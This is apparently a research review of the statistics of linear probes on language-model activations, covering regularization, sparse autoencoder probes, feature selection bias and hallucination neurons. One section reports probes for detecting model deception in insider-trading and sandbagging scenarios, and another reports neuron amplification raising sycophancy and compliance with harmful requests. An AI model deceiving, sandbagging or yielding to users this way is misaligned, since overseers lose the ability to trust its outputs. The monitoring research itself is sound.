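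Separable labels are a particular problem for logistic regression, the usual choice for a probe. If a set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights makes every prediction more confident and still correct, which improves the fit. Further doubling always improves it again, so no finite set of weights is best. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) gives the conditions under which this happens for normally distributed features, including ones that do predict the labels. In large samples, a finite solution almost always exists if the ratio p/n is below a threshold and almost never exists if it is above.

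The threshold is 1/2 when the classes are balanced and the features are useless, which agrees with Cover. It falls as the features become more informative, because the classes become easier to separate. It also falls as the classes become less balanced. With 90% of the labels in one class and useless features, it is 0.255, so a probe with 200 features needs about 785 examples, compared with 400 when the classes are balanced. In simulations with 4,000 examples, Candès and Sur found a finite solution in every run with p/n below 0.24 and in none with p/n above 0.28.

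The medical probes had between 0.66 and 0.85 neurons per training example, which is above the threshold's highest possible value. If the neurons behave roughly like normally distributed features, logistic regression without a penalty would have had no finite solution on any of the four full layers. In that case, the penalty alone determined the size of the full probe's weights.

### Noise that accumulates

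Extra features can make a probe worse even when it is not near a peak or a separability threshold. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*, studied a classifier that treats each feature separately. Its weight for a feature is the difference between the two classes' averages on that feature, divided by the feature's variance. Because it ignores correlations, this classifier avoids the unstable weights that least squares produces near k = n. But each average has sampling error, and the errors add up across features.

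For two classes of equal size and k independent features with variance 1, their result for the share of mistakes on new inputs is approximately

1 − Φ(D / (2√(D + 4k/n))).

Here D is the squared difference between the classes' true averages, summed over the k features, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature on which the classes don't differ adds nothing to D but still adds 4/n under the square root.

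With 60 training examples and 20 useful features with a total D of 9, the classifier would be wrong 6.7% of the time if it knew the averages exactly. With estimated averages, its error is about 8%. Adding 180 useless features raises the error to 17%, and adding 4,480 raises it to 40%. Fan and Fan prove that the error can approach 50% as features accumulate, even when a perfect classifier would make no mistakes.

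Their simulation had correlated features and mostly weak signals. About 90 of the 4,500 features differed between the classes, and the classifier learned from 30 examples of each class. Using every feature, it misclassified 25.2% of new examples. When they ranked the features by t-statistic (the difference between the class averages divided by its standard error) and used only the top ones, the lowest error was 1.28%. When they ranked the features by their true differences instead, the lowest error was 0.20%.

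Both minimums come from comparing the test errors for every possible number of features. Choosing the number from the training data alone gives a fairer figure of 1.54%, with about 30 features selected on average. This is fewer than the 90 that carried signal, because many of the differences were too small to be worth estimating from 60 examples. On leukaemia data with 7,129 genes and 38 training samples, the same procedure kept 11 genes and misclassified one of 34 new samples.

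### Compressing the representation before probing

A language model learns its representation from vast amounts of unlabelled text, but a researcher probing it has only a few labelled examples. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses how many features a probe should receive in this situation. It replaces the language model with a simpler method, principal component analysis of unlabelled data, then fits least squares to the top k components on a separate set of n labelled examples. In the basic version, the data vary equally in all directions except one, along which they vary more. The label may depend on that dominant direction, on the others, or on both.

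They divide the error in the probe's weights into three terms:

- **Missing signal** is the part of the true relationship that the probe cannot reach. It lies in the discarded components or, if k exceeds n, in directions among the kept components that n examples leave undetermined.
- **Leaked signal** arises if a discarded component is correlated with the kept ones in the labelled data. The fit then attributes some of the discarded component's effect to the kept ones, which biases their weights. This term is zero for independent features, and it was small in the settings that the authors plotted.
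- **Variance** is the error from noisy labels and from discarded signal that acts as noise. For k below n, it is the noise multiplied by k/(n − k), which is the large-sample form of the k/(n − k − 1) in the least-squares formula. It has the same peak at k = n.

Discarding components increases the missing signal and usually the leak. If k is below n, it also moves the probe away from the peak. The balance between these effects depends on how much labelled and unlabelled data there is. Njaradi and colleagues describe three regimes for a label that depends on the dominant direction. If both kinds of data are scarce, the components are too unreliable to choose between, and it is best to keep nearly all of them. If unlabelled data are plentiful but labelled data are scarce, it is best to compress, sometimes to only a few components. If labelled data are plentiful, the probe can estimate all the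 weights well and needs little compression. Njaradi and colleagues consider the second regime the most typical of modern machine learning.

When unlabelled data is unlimited and labelled examples outnumber features, discarding the last few components helps if p/n, the ratio of features to labelled examples, is above Sq/(1 + Sq). Here S is the sum of the squared true weights divided by the noise variance, and q is the share of that sum outside the dominant direction. In the 200-feature example, S = 1 and q = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.1/1.1, or 1 in 11. A 200-feature probe would therefore need 2,200 labelled examples before the full representation was worth keeping, which is close to the 2,001 found above. Under this formula, noisier labels favour smaller probes, because more noise lowers S and therefore the threshold.

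The authors tested these predictions on Pythia, a family of language models released with copies saved throughout training. In the main test they used the smallest version, which has 70 million parameters and a final layer of 512 features. They computed principal components from the model's representations of its own training text, then trained linear probes to classify film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. They varied the number of labelled sentences from 100 to 67,349 and used copies of the model ranging from barely trained to fully trained.

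With 2,000 labelled sentences, accuracy peaked at an intermediate number of components, and copies of the model trained for longer benefited from stronger compression. With the largest sets, accuracy rose steadily with the number of components and was highest when all were kept. Both findings agree with the theory, even though the probes were classifiers trained by gradient descent with a slight penalty on their weights, which is not the exact setting of the formulas.

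Njaradi and colleagues also report that compressed probes always matched or beat the full 512 features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they chose the best of 14 sizes by accuracy on the same 872 validation sentences they used to report the result. One of the 14 sizes was the full 512, so the chosen size could hardly score worse than the full set.

The paper tested the mechanism more directly by replacing up to 80% of the training labels with random ones, in nine language tasks and two sizes of Pythia, while leaving the validation labels alone. The best number of components, averaged over the tasks, fell by 40% in the smaller model and 51% in the larger. On SST-2 in the smaller model, it fell from about 327 to 154. The noise didn't change the representations, so smaller probes did better only because the weights had become harder to learn. The best number rose in one task,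 WNLI, which has only 634 training examples and a validation set that often repeats training sentences with the opposite label.

The film-review test also has an exception. With about 100 labelled sentences, the best number of components was high again, although the theory typically favours compression when labels are scarce and text is plentiful. The authors suggest that sentiment depends only weakly on the components that vary most in the training text, so discarding the rest loses too much. Their theory predicts that compression helps less when the label and the dominant direction are poorly aligned. But they note that the best number varied more between runs with the fewest labels. With 872 validation sentences, chance alone can move a measured accuracy by more than a percentage point, which could easily change which of 14 similar component counts scores highest.

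## Does regularization remove the effect, and what remains?

Regularization adds a penalty on large weights to a probe's training objective. The probe then fits its training examples less closely, but its weights vary less from one training sample to another. If a full probe does worse than a small one only because its weights are unreliable, a well-chosen penalty should remove much of the difference. How much it removes depends on the kind of penalty and on how many features carry the signal.

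### Three ways to restrain a full probe

Ridge regression picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If the training examples' squared coordinates along a principal component sum to d², ridge multiplies the least-squares weight on that component by d²/(d² + λ). With λ = 200, a component with d² = 1,000 keeps 83% of its weight and one with d² = 50 keeps 20%. Ridge therefore shrinks weights most in the directions where the training examples vary least, which is also where least-squares weights are least stable.

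Principal-component regression is an all-or-nothing version of ridge. It keeps the full least-squares weights on the top few components and sets the others to zero. Both methods decide which directions to suppress by how much the features vary along them, without using the labels.

The lasso penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the penalty grows at the same rate however small a weight is. A feature's weight stays at zero unless increasing its size would reduce the error faster than it adds to the penalty, and for many features it wouldn't. Under ridge, the rate at which the penalty grows shrinks to zero as the weight approaches zero, so ridge hardly ever sets a weight to exactly zero.

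Researchers rarely know the right λ in advance, so they usually fit the probe at many values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out examples. The sequence of probes fitted as λ increases is called the regularization path. At λ = 0 a ridge probe is plain least squares, and as λ grows without limit the weights shrink to zero and the probe predicts the average. Each probe on the path has its own test score, so a faithfulness score that divides by the full probe's result also varies with λ, and a published percentage gives its value at only one λ.

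### The path for the 200-feature example

In the earlier example, the signal and noise each had a variance of 1, and 20 of the 200 independent features carried 0.9 of the signal variance. With 500 examples and no penalty, the full probe had an R² of 0.17 and the 20-feature probe had an R² of 0.43, which is 258% of the full probe's.

Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, derive the lowest error that ridge can reach in this setting. For independent features and noise that all have variance 1, the test error at the best penalty is approximately

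½ × [1 − a + √((1 + a)² + 4α²)], with a = α²(1 − γ)/γ.

Here α² is the signal variance and γ = p/n. The formula becomes exact as p and n grow in proportion. With γ = 200/500 = 0.4 and α² = 1, a is 1.5 and the error is ½ × (−0.5 + √10.25) = 1.351. The full probe's R² is 1 − 1.351/2 = 0.3246, and the 20-feature probe scores 0.4270/0.3246, or 132%.

Dobriban and Wager assume that every feature has a small random effect, whereas the example has 20 strong features and 180 weak ones. This difference doesn't matter for ridge. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) shows that with independent normal features of equal variance, ridge's average error depends only on the total signal, not on how it is divided among the features. It also shows that the best λ is p times the noise variance divided by the signal variance, regardless of the number of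 training examples, which gives λ = 200 in the example.

The table follows the full probe along its path, using Dobriban and Wager's formula for penalties other than the best one. The small probe stays at its least-squares R² of 0.427. (Giving it a tuned penalty of its own would raise this only to 0.428.)

| Ridge penalty (λ) | R², all 200 features | Ratio, 20 features to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 258% |
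| 20 | 0.22 | 191% |
| 50 | 0.27 | 157% |
| 200 (best) | 0.32 | 132% |
| 500 | 0.29 | 146% |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 186% |
| 5,000 | 0.08 | 525% |

The same two sets of features, with the same data, can thus give a ratio anywhere from 132% upwards, depending on the penalty. A penalty that is too strong or too weak inflates the ratio. Tuning the penalty also lets the full probe overtake the small one at about 1,750 examples instead of 2,001.

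Ridge helps most when the labels are noisy. Dobriban and Wager show that when there are more examples than features, the best ridge probe's advantage over least squares disappears as the signal-to-noise ratio grows.

### When more features cannot hurt a ridge probe

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a ridge probe with the best penalty never gets worse on average as the number of examples grows. This rules out the peak in error that least squares shows when examples and features are about equal in number. The proof assumes independent normal features of equal variance and labels that are a linear function of the features plus noise. Under those assumptions the average test error at the best penalty is

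σ² + the average of Σ σ²/(dᵢ² + λ),

where σ² is the noise variance and the sum runs over the p principal directions of the training data. An additional example can raise each dᵢ² or leave it alone, but can't lower it. Every term in the sum therefore falls or stays the same.

They prove a similar result for the number of features. With the best penalty at each size, adding dimensions to the probe's input never raises the average error. This doesn't contradict the 132% above, because the theorem compares random subspaces of the full feature space and doesn't cover subsets chosen for their usefulness. In the example, a random 20-dimensional subspace captures a tenth of the signal on average, while the small probe receives the 20 features that carry nine tenths of it.

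The 500 random neurons in Vankadaru and colleagues' medical study are closer to what the theorem describes. Neurons in a layer are neither independent nor equal in variance, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. But the theorem does suggest that a full ridge probe with a well-tuned penalty would have trailed the random neurons by much less, or not at all. The L1 probe roughly tied with the random neurons, which is consistent with this.

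Nakkiran and colleagues also give a case where a second training example increases the average error even with the best ridge penalty. Each example has exactly one of two features active. In 98% of examples the clean feature is active and the label is 1. In the other 2% the noisy feature is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The average error at the best penalty is below 8.157 with one training example and above 8.179 with two. Ridge applies the same λ to both features, although a heavy penalty would be better for the noisy feature and a light one for the clean feature.

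Their experiments also covered models that the theorems did not. With tuned penalties, the peak disappeared in classifiers built on random features of clothing images, and the test error of convolutional networks on the CIFAR-100 image set fell almost steadily with size. The best penalty varied with the size of the network, so a study that trains its small and full probes with the same fixed penalty is likely to handicap at least one of them.

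### Why the lasso can exploit sparsity

Ridge leaves the ratio at 132% because it can't take advantage of the signal being concentrated in 20 features. This limitation follows from rotational invariance, which Ng (2004) analyzes in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. A method is rotationally invariant if its predictions stay the same when the training and test inputs undergo the same rotation, which makes each new feature a mixture of the old ones. Ridge has this property because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. After a typical rotation of the 200-feature example, all 200 new features carry some of the signal and no small subset is sufficient. Ridge still does exactly as well as it did on the original data, so it can't have been using the original data's sparsity.

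A rotation changes the sum of absolute weights. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of 1, but turning them by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which sum to about 1.41. The lasso penalizes this sum, so it favors solutions that use few of the original features.

Ng proves that L1-penalized logistic regression can need far fewer examples than L2-penalized logistic regression. With the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to learn well grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For any rotationally invariant method, there is some problem where a single feature determines the label, yet the number of examples needed is at least proportional to the number of features. Such methods include L2-penalized logistic regression and any rotationally invariant classifier trained on the top principal components, provided that the researcher doesn't first rescale each feature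 separately. Ng also ran simulations with 100 examples and one relevant feature, tuning both penalties on held-out data. As the total number of features rose to 1,000, the L1 probe's error hardly changed, while the L2 probe's error climbed towards 50%.

Having more examples than features does not remove the gap. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies logistic regression in which only s of the p features matter. With n examples, every rotationally invariant method has an excess loss of at least order (p − 1)/n, while a method that favors sparse weights can reduce this to order s log p/n. The paper's sparse method is ordinary gradient descent with each weight written as the product of two trainable numbers, which makes small weights grow slowly.

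The cause is the randomness of yes/no labels. Ghosh and colleagues show that an invariant method could recover the weights exactly if it were trained on the true probability of "yes" for each input and had more examples than features. Real probing data rarely includes these probabilities. An earlier paper on regression, *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), includes a test on clothing images. An ordinary network and one with product weights both reached 85% accuracy, but the ordinary one had more trouble ignoring random pixels added to each image.

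In the 200-feature example, 500 examples are enough to distinguish strong features from weak ones. Each strong feature has a true weight of 0.21 and each weak one 0.024, and least-squares weights in the full probe have a standard error of 0.058. A strong weight is almost four standard errors from zero, and a weak one less than half a standard error. For the lasso at its best penalty, the standard large-sample calculation gives a test error of about 1.23 and an R² of about 0.38. The small probe's ratio is then about 111%, against 132% with ridge and 258% with no penalty. It stays above 100% because with the lasso the useful features must be identified from noisy data and their weights are shrunk, whereas the small probe starts with the right 20.

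The lasso's advantage depends on a few of the probe's input features carrying most of the signal. If many features each contribute a little, ridge is a better fit. Dobriban and Wager note that ridge-type methods classify documents well from word counts, even with far more features than examples, and cite a comparison on biological data in which ridge beat the lasso.

### Tuned full probes on 113 tasks

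Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether small probes still beat a properly tuned full probe on a real language model. They collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another and whether a text is spam. For each task, they read the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 and the last token of the text. These activations have about 3,500 features, and the probes were trained on 2 to 1,024 examples, so there were always fewer examples than features.

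The small probes used sparse autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The researchers ranked the latents by how much their average activation differed between the two classes of training examples, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them. They compared these probes with five methods that used the raw activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty, logistic regression on up to 100 principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Each method had ten possible settings, which for logistic regression were penalty strengths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵.

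For every task, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the competing methods available and once with SAE probes added. The difference measures how much SAE probes help someone who must pick a method before seeing the test results.

With up to 1,024 balanced examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help on average with any smaller number of examples, or when one class made up as little as 5% of the data. The researchers then flipped up to half of the training labels. With the validation labels also unreliable, they compared one SAE probe directly with L2 logistic regression, and the SAE probe again had no average advantage. When the test data was not shifted, results were similar for a second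 model, Llama-3.1-8B.

Among the competitors at layer 20, L2 logistic regression on the full activations most often had the best test score. It beat principal-component regression, a kind of small probe, on most tasks, even though it had more than three weights per example. So a full probe can still perform well with many more features than examples if the researcher tunes its penalty.

Two choices in the comparison may have worked against SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues picked layer 20 because the competing methods did best there. When several methods had perfect validation scores, as often happened with very few examples, they picked an SAE probe even if another method would have done better on the test. The tie-breaking can't fully explain the SAE probes' weaker results, because the best SAE probe also had a lower average test score than the baseline in a direct comparison.

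SAE latents are not a subset of the raw activations, so an SAE probe could have won for reasons unrelated to the number of weights. It still seldom won, which is evidence that a few well-chosen features offer little protection beyond what a tuned penalty already provides.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), of OpenAI, report a result more favorable to SAEs in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They probed a version of GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. One probe used about 1,000 SAE latents, each represented by its highest activation anywhere in the text. In most of the tasks, it beat a tuned probe on the raw activations at the last token, but it had the advantage of using every token. On sentiment, they also tried SAE latents from the last token alone, and a probe on these did about as well as the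 raw probe.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of such a mismatch on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that pooled over all tokens beat the last-token competitors 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for SAE probes limited to the last token. When they added a competitor that learned which tokens to attend to, the pooled probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

In Tillman and Mossing's tuning, the best setting was C = 0.001 for raw activations and C = 0.1 for SAE latents, so the raw probe needed a penalty 100 times stronger. The common default of C = 1 would have been far too weak for both. Switching between L1 and L2 penalties made no noticeable difference, which suggests that a penalty's strength can matter more in practice than its type.

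### What changed since the earlier post

In an earlier, more hopeful LessWrong post, Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to a researcher's tools, especially when data were scarce or corrupted. They tested the same layer of the same model on just over 60 tasks. SAE probes beat the best competitor in 27% of the combinations of task and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. SAE probes won on at least 40% of tasks when 30% of the training labels were flipped, and on more than 60% when the share of flipped labels was higher.

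A note later added to the top of the post calls the new results "substantially more negative". It says that SAE probes do not consistently beat competing methods, and that ordinary logistic regression worked as well even in the case studies that had most excited the authors, such as finding mislabelled examples in a dataset. The paper, which has nearly twice as many tasks as the post, describes the same pattern, in which apparent advantages for SAEs disappeared once the researchers built better competing methods.

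The rule for choosing probes also changed. The post settled on the largest SAE after seeing which one beat the competitors most often on test data. This favored the SAE side, but the post also chose the best competitor by its test score, which favored the other side. The paper chose methods by validation score. It did not test each change separately, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

The post's numbers were also less favorable than its conclusion. SAE probes won in 35% of cases and tied or lost in the other 65%, and the authors noted that the probes' losses, like their wins, were largest when there were few examples. Occasional wins are useful only if a researcher can predict where they will occur, and judging by the paper, validation scores were not good enough for that.

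### Wins that more data would not remove

All the explanations so far rely on limited training data. A small probe can also beat the full representation because the test inputs come from a different setting than the training data, and more training examples of the same kind would not change that.

Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes. Feature A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a variance of 1. In the training setting, feature B has the same averages but a variance of only 0.25, so the best linear probe gives it four times the weight of A. This probe is right 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a probe on A alone. If B is unrelated to the class in a new setting and averages zero, the two-feature probe's accuracy drops to 67.3%, while the probe on A alone stays at 84.1%. Unlimited training data from the old setting would not help, because the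 weights were already the best possible there.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, report a similar result for probes that detect deception. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations in role-playing scenarios where the model had a chance to lie, then tested them in three other settings. In two, the model acted as a trader and either reported on its use of insider information or answered a question about that use after hiding it. In the third, "sandbagging", the model was told to do badly on some tasks.

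They computed the principal components of the role-playing activations, kept the top 100, and searched these for a small set that transferred well. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC in the new setting. They always fit the probe's weights on the role-playing data.

| Probe trained on role-playing data | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
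| Full representation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |

With a floor of 0.5, the components from the search score 208% and 313% of the full probe. They numbered about 15 for the report and 14 for sandbagging. (In the remaining setting, the full probe already reached 0.874, which left little room for improvement.)

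These percentages overstate what a researcher could achieve without data from the new setting, because the search used labelled examples from it. Yoo and Skapars scored each chosen set on examples not used in the search, but these also came from the new setting. They call the result an upper bound on transfer. With the same labels, a researcher could also train a full probe directly on the new setting. Even a probe limited to the 100 components reached 0.936 and 0.869 when trained this way.

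The language model's choices are a fairer test. Yoo and Skapars showed GPT-5-mini the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate how useful the component would be for spotting deception elsewhere. A probe on the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs beat the full probe in all three settings. The margin was wide on the insider-trading report and small on sandbagging.

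Some of this gain may still come from estimation error. After Yoo and Skapars removed ambiguous cases, only 231 role-playing examples were left for a representation with 4,096 features, and they used one fixed penalty throughout. They didn't test whether a different penalty or more role-playing data would have improved the full probe. But having few weights was clearly not enough to produce the gain. A probe that used the same number of components, taken in order of variance, did far worse than the one from the search in both difficult settings. Components with large weights in the role-playing probe transferred no better than the full representation.

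Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite when they changed the test data for eight of their tasks, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The small SAE probes often did worse than full logistic regression. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that SAE probes trained on English text transferred poorly to other languages, and worse than raw probes in two of four comparisons overall.

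The two sets of results are consistent given how the researchers chose the features. Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents that separated the classes in the training setting, a procedure that doesn't favor latents that will work elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars got no benefit from choosing features this way either. Their gains came from components selected with data from the new setting, or with a language model's judgment about what would carry over.

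Researchers disagree about whether poor transfer counts against SAEs. In an online discussion with Google DeepMind researchers whose SAE probes had transferred badly, Sam Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, argued that even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce small probes that generalize better. He concluded that their failure is weak evidence about the SAE's quality. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a probe on the right concepts should at least perform nearly as well as an ordinary linear probe, and that a large gap suggests the SAE has missed those concepts.

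Marks thought a fairer test would let people choose a probe's latents based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried an automated version on three of the shifted tasks. They had a language model, OpenAI's o1, rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the low-ranked ones. This raised AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks and failed on the third. Yoo and Skapars's gain of 0.175 on the insider-trading report is much larger, but it comes from one model and one set of training scenarios.

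## Does a winning small probe show where the information is?

A small probe that scores as well as the full one shows that its k features are enough to predict the label, but the same information may also be in other features. If a layer contained ten exact copies of one informative neuron, a probe on any single copy would do as well as a probe on all ten, and a researcher who identified that copy as the only neuron for the property would miss the other nine. The study of false medical answers is a milder case, since 500 neurons drawn at random did almost as well as 500 selected ones. Researchers often care most about location because they hope to monitor or switch off the neurons responsible for a behaviour.

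### How the lasso chooses among similar neurons

Researchers who want a short list of neurons often train a probe with an L1 penalty and keep the neurons with nonzero weights. When several neurons are strongly correlated, chance largely determines which of them make the list.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, each have a true correlation of 0.30 with the label and a correlation of 0.95 with each other. In a sample of 200 examples, their measured correlations with the label will typically differ by about 0.02, so suppose A's is 0.31 and B's is 0.29. With all variables standardized, the lasso leaves a neuron's weight at zero if its covariance with the unexplained part of the label is below a threshold set by the penalty. If the threshold is 0.10, A gets a weight of 0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21. B would have explained most of what A explains, so B's covariance with the unexplained part falls to 0.29 − 0.95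 × 0.21 = 0.09, which is below the threshold, and its weight stays at zero.

Another sample could just as easily put B at 0.31 and A at 0.29, in which case the lasso would keep B and drop A. In this example, it keeps only one of the two in about 60% of samples. The probe predicts about equally well with either one, so you can't tell from its score that another sample could have produced a different list.

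Ridge spreads the weight across both neurons, because two weights of 0.1 have a smaller sum of squares (0.02) than a single weight of 0.2 (0.04). A ranking of neurons by ridge weight can therefore differ considerably from the list lasso selects using the same data.

### A few neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's feed-forward neurons can predict whether its answer is false. They asked six models each TriviaQA question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They then measured the size of the vector each neuron added to its layer's output, relative to the whole output. They averaged this ratio separately over the words that contained the answer and over the other words.

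They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else, including the answer words of true responses. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". They set the penalty to maximize the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. The second term was meant to keep out neurons that the model needs for other purposes. This procedure selected about 160 neurons in Mistral-7B and nine in Llama-3.1-8B, out of roughly 459,000 in each.

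As a control, Gao and colleagues trained probes on the same number of random neurons. On TriviaQA, the H-Neuron probes were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate in every model, for example 78.4% against 61.7% in Mistral-7B. They were also more accurate on web questions (NQ-Open) and biomedical questions (BioASQ), which were not used to select the neurons. The random-neuron probe did better only in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where it scored 50.6% against 43.1%.

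Gao and colleagues also multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, the models were generally more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. They concluded that these neurons promote compliance in general, and that making up an answer is one form of it.

### What a re-examination confirmed

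*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search on Gemma 3 4B, one of the original six models, and on MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. It treats detection and localization as separate claims.

Detection still worked with only two to nine neurons. The probes' AUROCs on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open were 0.811, 0.974 and 0.628 for Gemma, and 0.735, 0.955 and 0.612 for MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues describe some of these results as stronger than the original ones, but they compare the AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a different quantity, the difference in accuracy between selected and random neurons.

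The evidence did not support locating the information in the selected neurons. The first of three checks in Gemma tested whether each selected neuron had a close substitute among the unselected ones. The second repeated the selection on five bootstrap samples, with examples drawn at random with replacement, and measured the overlap between lists by the Jaccard index (the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either). The third compared the lasso's list with the top neurons under an L2 penalty.

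| Test in Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | over 30% |
| Average Jaccard index between bootstrap lists | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 | below 0.7 |
| Share of the lasso's list also at the top under L2 | 10% | 25% | 0% | below 50% |

The authors call the thresholds in the last column rules of thumb, and BioASQ's 0.69 narrowly misses one. They expected the overall pattern because the lasso chooses arbitrarily among correlated features, as Zou and Hastie described in 2005. A Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two lists of ten neurons share about six.

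Comparing datasets gave similar results. The TriviaQA list shared four neurons with the BioASQ list and one with the NQ-Open list, far more than chance would produce among 348,160 neurons. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, yet a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. So neurons that the BioASQ search had not selected could predict errors on BioASQ. However, the lists and the transfer scores come from separate runs, and the selection varies somewhat between runs.

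The evidence on suppression is weaker than the evidence on detection. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the H-Neurons do have an effect as a group, because setting them to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop. But suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, and the significance test compared suppressing the H-Neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. In MedGemma on BioASQ, suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Moreover, if the H-Neurons caused false answers, suppressing them should have made the models more accurate.

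Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, set H-Neurons to zero in three models and found no significant effect on the share of false answers, which changed by 0.19 percentage points. This does not contradict the original suppression results, which concerned compliance rather than accuracy.

Vaddi and Vaddi mainly studied transfer between six fields, including law, finance and computer code. Their probes averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. Vaddi and Vaddi inferred that each field has its own hallucination neurons. But even within a field, retraining with another random seed changed over a third of a typical list of neurons (the average Jaccard index was 0.467). A probe that relies on one arbitrary neuron from a correlated group may also fail in a field where those neurons no longer vary together. Poor transfer is therefore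 weak evidence that different fields have different hallucination neurons.

Substitutes also exist for tasks other than hallucination detection. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B by how well they indicated a language skill, then trained probes on successive groups of 64 down the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually, and even the lowest groups beat the random baseline.

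### Selection bias

A small probe can also win because the researcher chose its features using the same examples it was scored on. Suppose there are 100 examples, half in each class, and 10,000 features of pure noise. By chance, the two classes' averages on a feature typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. The researcher picks the 20 features with the largest differences across all 100 examples, where the differences average about 0.67 standard deviations, and then runs ten-fold cross-validation with a probe that weights each feature by the difference between the class averages.

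The expected accuracy is about 91%, even though the features carry no information and the probe would get 50% on new examples. Cross-validation doesn't correct this, because the researcher chose the features before dividing the examples. A probe on all 10,000 features would score about 50% in the same cross-validation, because no features were selected for it. Selection bias therefore inflates the numerator of a faithfulness score but not the denominator. If both probes have a true AUROC of 0.75 and the bias raises the small probe's to 0.78, faithfulness is 0.28/0.25, or 112%.

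In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) demonstrated the problem on 62 colon tissue samples with measurements of 2,000 genes. They shuffled the "tumour" and "normal" labels at random, so that no gene could predict them. They then repeatedly trained a linear classifier and discarded the genes with the smallest weights. When they cross-validated only the final classifier, the error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error was between 40% and 45%.

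With the true labels, the bias was smaller but still large enough to mislead. Another selection method appeared to reach a 6.5% error with three genes, but the corrected error was about 15% with more than seven genes.

The bias shrinks as the number of examples grows. With about 17,000 examples, as in the medical study, instead of 100, the pure-noise procedure would give an accuracy of about 54%. This bias also cannot explain the H-Neurons' success on BioASQ and NQ-Open, because Gao and colleagues chose the neurons using TriviaQA.

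Using the scored examples to choose k or the penalty causes a similar bias, even if the researcher selects features correctly. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated data sets of 40 samples and 6,000 meaningless features. For each data set, they tuned a classifier whose single setting controls how many features it uses, and recorded the lowest cross-validated error. This error averaged 37.8% and was below 30% in 18.5% of the data sets, although the true error was always 50%.

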